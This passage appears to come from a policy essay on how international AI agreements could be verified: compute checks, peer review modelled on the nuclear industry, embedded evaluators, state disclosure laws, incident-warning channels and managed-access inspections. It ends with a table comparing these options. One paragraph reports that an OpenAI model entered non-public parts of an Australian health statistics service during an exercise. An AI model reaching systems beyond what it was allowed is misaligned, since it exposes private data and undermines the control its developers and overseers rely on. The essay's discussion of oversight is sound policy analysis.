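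*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A government would have to defeat several layers at once to cheat safely. But the paper acknowledged that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

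Checks on computing could cover military projects if both countries included military data centres, since chips do the same kinds of calculation for an army as for a bank. The checks would reveal little about how an army used a model after training it, because adapting and running a model can take far less computing than training it.

Trump has rejected opening American AI to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", and put the American lead at a year or more. If he is right about the lead, Chinese inspectors would learn more from an American laboratory than American inspectors would from a Chinese one. But inspectors can check the number of chips and the length of a training run without seeing how the model works, much as inspectors under the 1986 Stockholm agreement could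 count tanks without entering them. Inspections would also give the United States earlier warning if its lead were shrinking. The leading country would still have more secrets at risk, so it would probably want something extra in return.

### Reviewing companies in place of governments

Reviewers could examine the companies that build frontier models and publish findings about each company. These companies may have their own reasons to accept outside scrutiny, even if their government refuses it.

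American nuclear power companies set up a peer review of this kind after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced staff from different companies to inspect each plant. Its reports are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with the rest. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep at work. Early in 1988 the institute sent the company's board a scathing account of its management, and the top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that nuclear companies cared about one another's safety because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

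After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members, which include companies from the United States, Russia and China, review one another's plants. Rival great powers therefore already let foreign engineers into sensitive civilian sites, as long as companies run the visits and keep the results private.

AI companies have less reason to protect one another than American nuclear companies did. The nuclear companies mostly served separate regions, so they gained little when another company's plant closed. If a regulator shut down one AI developer, its customers could move to a rival the same day. A serious accident might still harm the whole industry, but each company may hope it will happen to someone else. The nuclear institute also worked alongside a regulator that could close plants.

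In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed his own company to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, accident records, and arguments among staff that would never appear in a report. How useful they are depends on whether the company can dismiss them and whether they can publish without its permission.

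On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor may be reluctant to criticise a company that selects and pays it.

American states can make some scrutiny compulsory. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of the developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later relies on disclosure instead. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days, and give the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives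 developers 72 hours to report an incident. Foreign reviewers could check whether each company has followed its published plan.

The federal government may overturn these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But so many of the leading developers are based in California that they would find it hard to avoid the state's rules by moving.

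China would be a harder case. Its regulators already examine chatbots before companies offer them to the public, but they look mainly for forbidden content. Chinese law restricts what companies may hand to foreign authorities, and in 2023 police visited or raided the offices of several foreign consulting firms. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to invite an American evaluator without the government's approval. A Chinese evaluator applying an agreed international test might be more acceptable, but foreign governments would have to trust that Chinese authorities had not influenced the results.

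### Narrow reviews and managed access

At the review conferences on nuclear weapons, governments tried to judge whole arsenals in public, which did little to change them. Governments might learn more from a confidential review of one shared danger. A natural choice is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. Such an accident could hurt any of the leading AI states, and officials can discuss how to prevent one without revealing their war plans.

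The US and Soviet governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement banned simulated attacks and other dangerous manoeuvres, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents. They kept the meetings as quiet as they could, and the agreement survived the worst years of the later Cold War. Each navy benefited directly because its own sailors were at risk.

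Another precedent is the convention governments signed after Chernobyl, which required them to notify others of accidents that might spread radiation across borders. It did not require them to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but all five permanent members of the UN Security Council said they would report those too. They were more willing to promise warnings of accidents involving their weapons than to accept criticism of those weapons.

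An AI agreement would need a clear threshold for when countries warn each other. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read individual patients' records. Australia would surely want to know, but it is unclear whether the United States should have told China. Officials might stop paying attention if they were warned about every such case, but warnings might come too late if they were limited to disasters.

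Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that governments start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. They could begin with the date of an incident, the type of system, the damage and whether the developer had regained control.

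A channel also fails if the other side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. At a yearly meeting to review past incidents, like the navies' meeting, an unanswered warning would at least be on the agenda.

For physical sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member that accuses another of cheating demand a challenge inspection at short notice. Under its "managed access" rules, the host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors choose only a random sample of rooms, but it must then try to answer their concerns in some other way. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it, so a great power would need 31 votes to block one.

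In an AI data centre, inspectors could check serial numbers, electricity meters and seals on the chips while the operator hid its screens. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the US law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, because a government cannot be sure that others will never use it.

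Confidential reviews also give voters, journalists and courts nothing to use. Governments could partly fix this by publishing a few figures, such as how many incidents each country reported and how many warnings it answered. These figures would reveal no technical secrets, but they could mislead, because a country that reported its incidents honestly would appear to have more accidents than one that reported none.

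### Whether every review needs a bargain

These designs may matter little if governments comply only when they gain from it, as Goldsmith and Posner argue. On this view, the United States and China will accept a demanding review only as part of a wider bargain, so negotiators should decide what each side will get before they argue about reviewers and schedules. China let in the American audit inspectors to keep its companies' access to investors, and the Soviet Union made concessions on emigration to get a conference held in Moscow.

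The US–China dialogue at least has the right people for a bargain, since Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs. China wants fewer restrictions on technology, and the United States wants reliable supplies of rare earths. Each could offer some of what the other wants in exchange for information about large training runs.

Recent events suggest such a bargain is not close. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, AsiaOne reported. An offer to sell more of them would therefore give China little reason to agree. Better chips might be a stronger incentive, but they would help China build the systems that worry Washington. In CNA's *Warm embrace,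 fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations.

The more secrets a review exposes, the more the reviewed state will want in return. An incident channel may need only a shared fear of accidents, while inspections of military data centres would probably need large concessions from both sides. This is more useful than the claim that every review needs a bargain, which is too strong if it means a separate concession each time. China has attended nine WTO reviews without getting a new concession for each, because they come with membership of an organisation it values. The naval officers met because both sides wanted fewer collisions, but if any shared benefit counts as a bargain, the claim becomes too flexible to test.

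### The options compared

The table applies four tests to the options. The answers assume that governments or companies set up each option as described above, which is far from certain for most of them.

| Option | Can a great power block it? | Can it leave cheaply? | Does it reach security uses? | Does it yield checkable facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, with reviews in a state's absence | Not easily once the rules exist, but it can refuse to join | Yes, though it loses its chance to reply | Only through public information | Some, and more about open states |
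| EU market access | Not directly, but it can threaten tariffs | No for firms with large European sales, yes for others | No | Yes, about models on the EU market |
| US–China checks on computing | Yes, either country can | Only if it cares little about seeing what its rival does | Yes, if they include military data centres | Yes, if the technology works |
| Embedded evaluators and the White House accord | Yes, by restricting what companies share | Yes, because the commitments are voluntary | Only through the civilian models that armies adapt | Yes, if evaluators can publish freely |
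| US state laws | The US government can try in court or Congress | Companies cannot, unless they give up business there | Hardly at all | Yes, where companies must publish or report |
| Confidential incident reports | Yes, by staying silent | Fairly cheaply, though it loses warnings | Yes, if both agree to include them | Mostly for the governments taking part |
| Managed access to sites | Only with many votes, unless its own law lets it refuse | Not if it loses access to its rival's sites | Yes, within limits | Yes, about chips and electricity, less about use |
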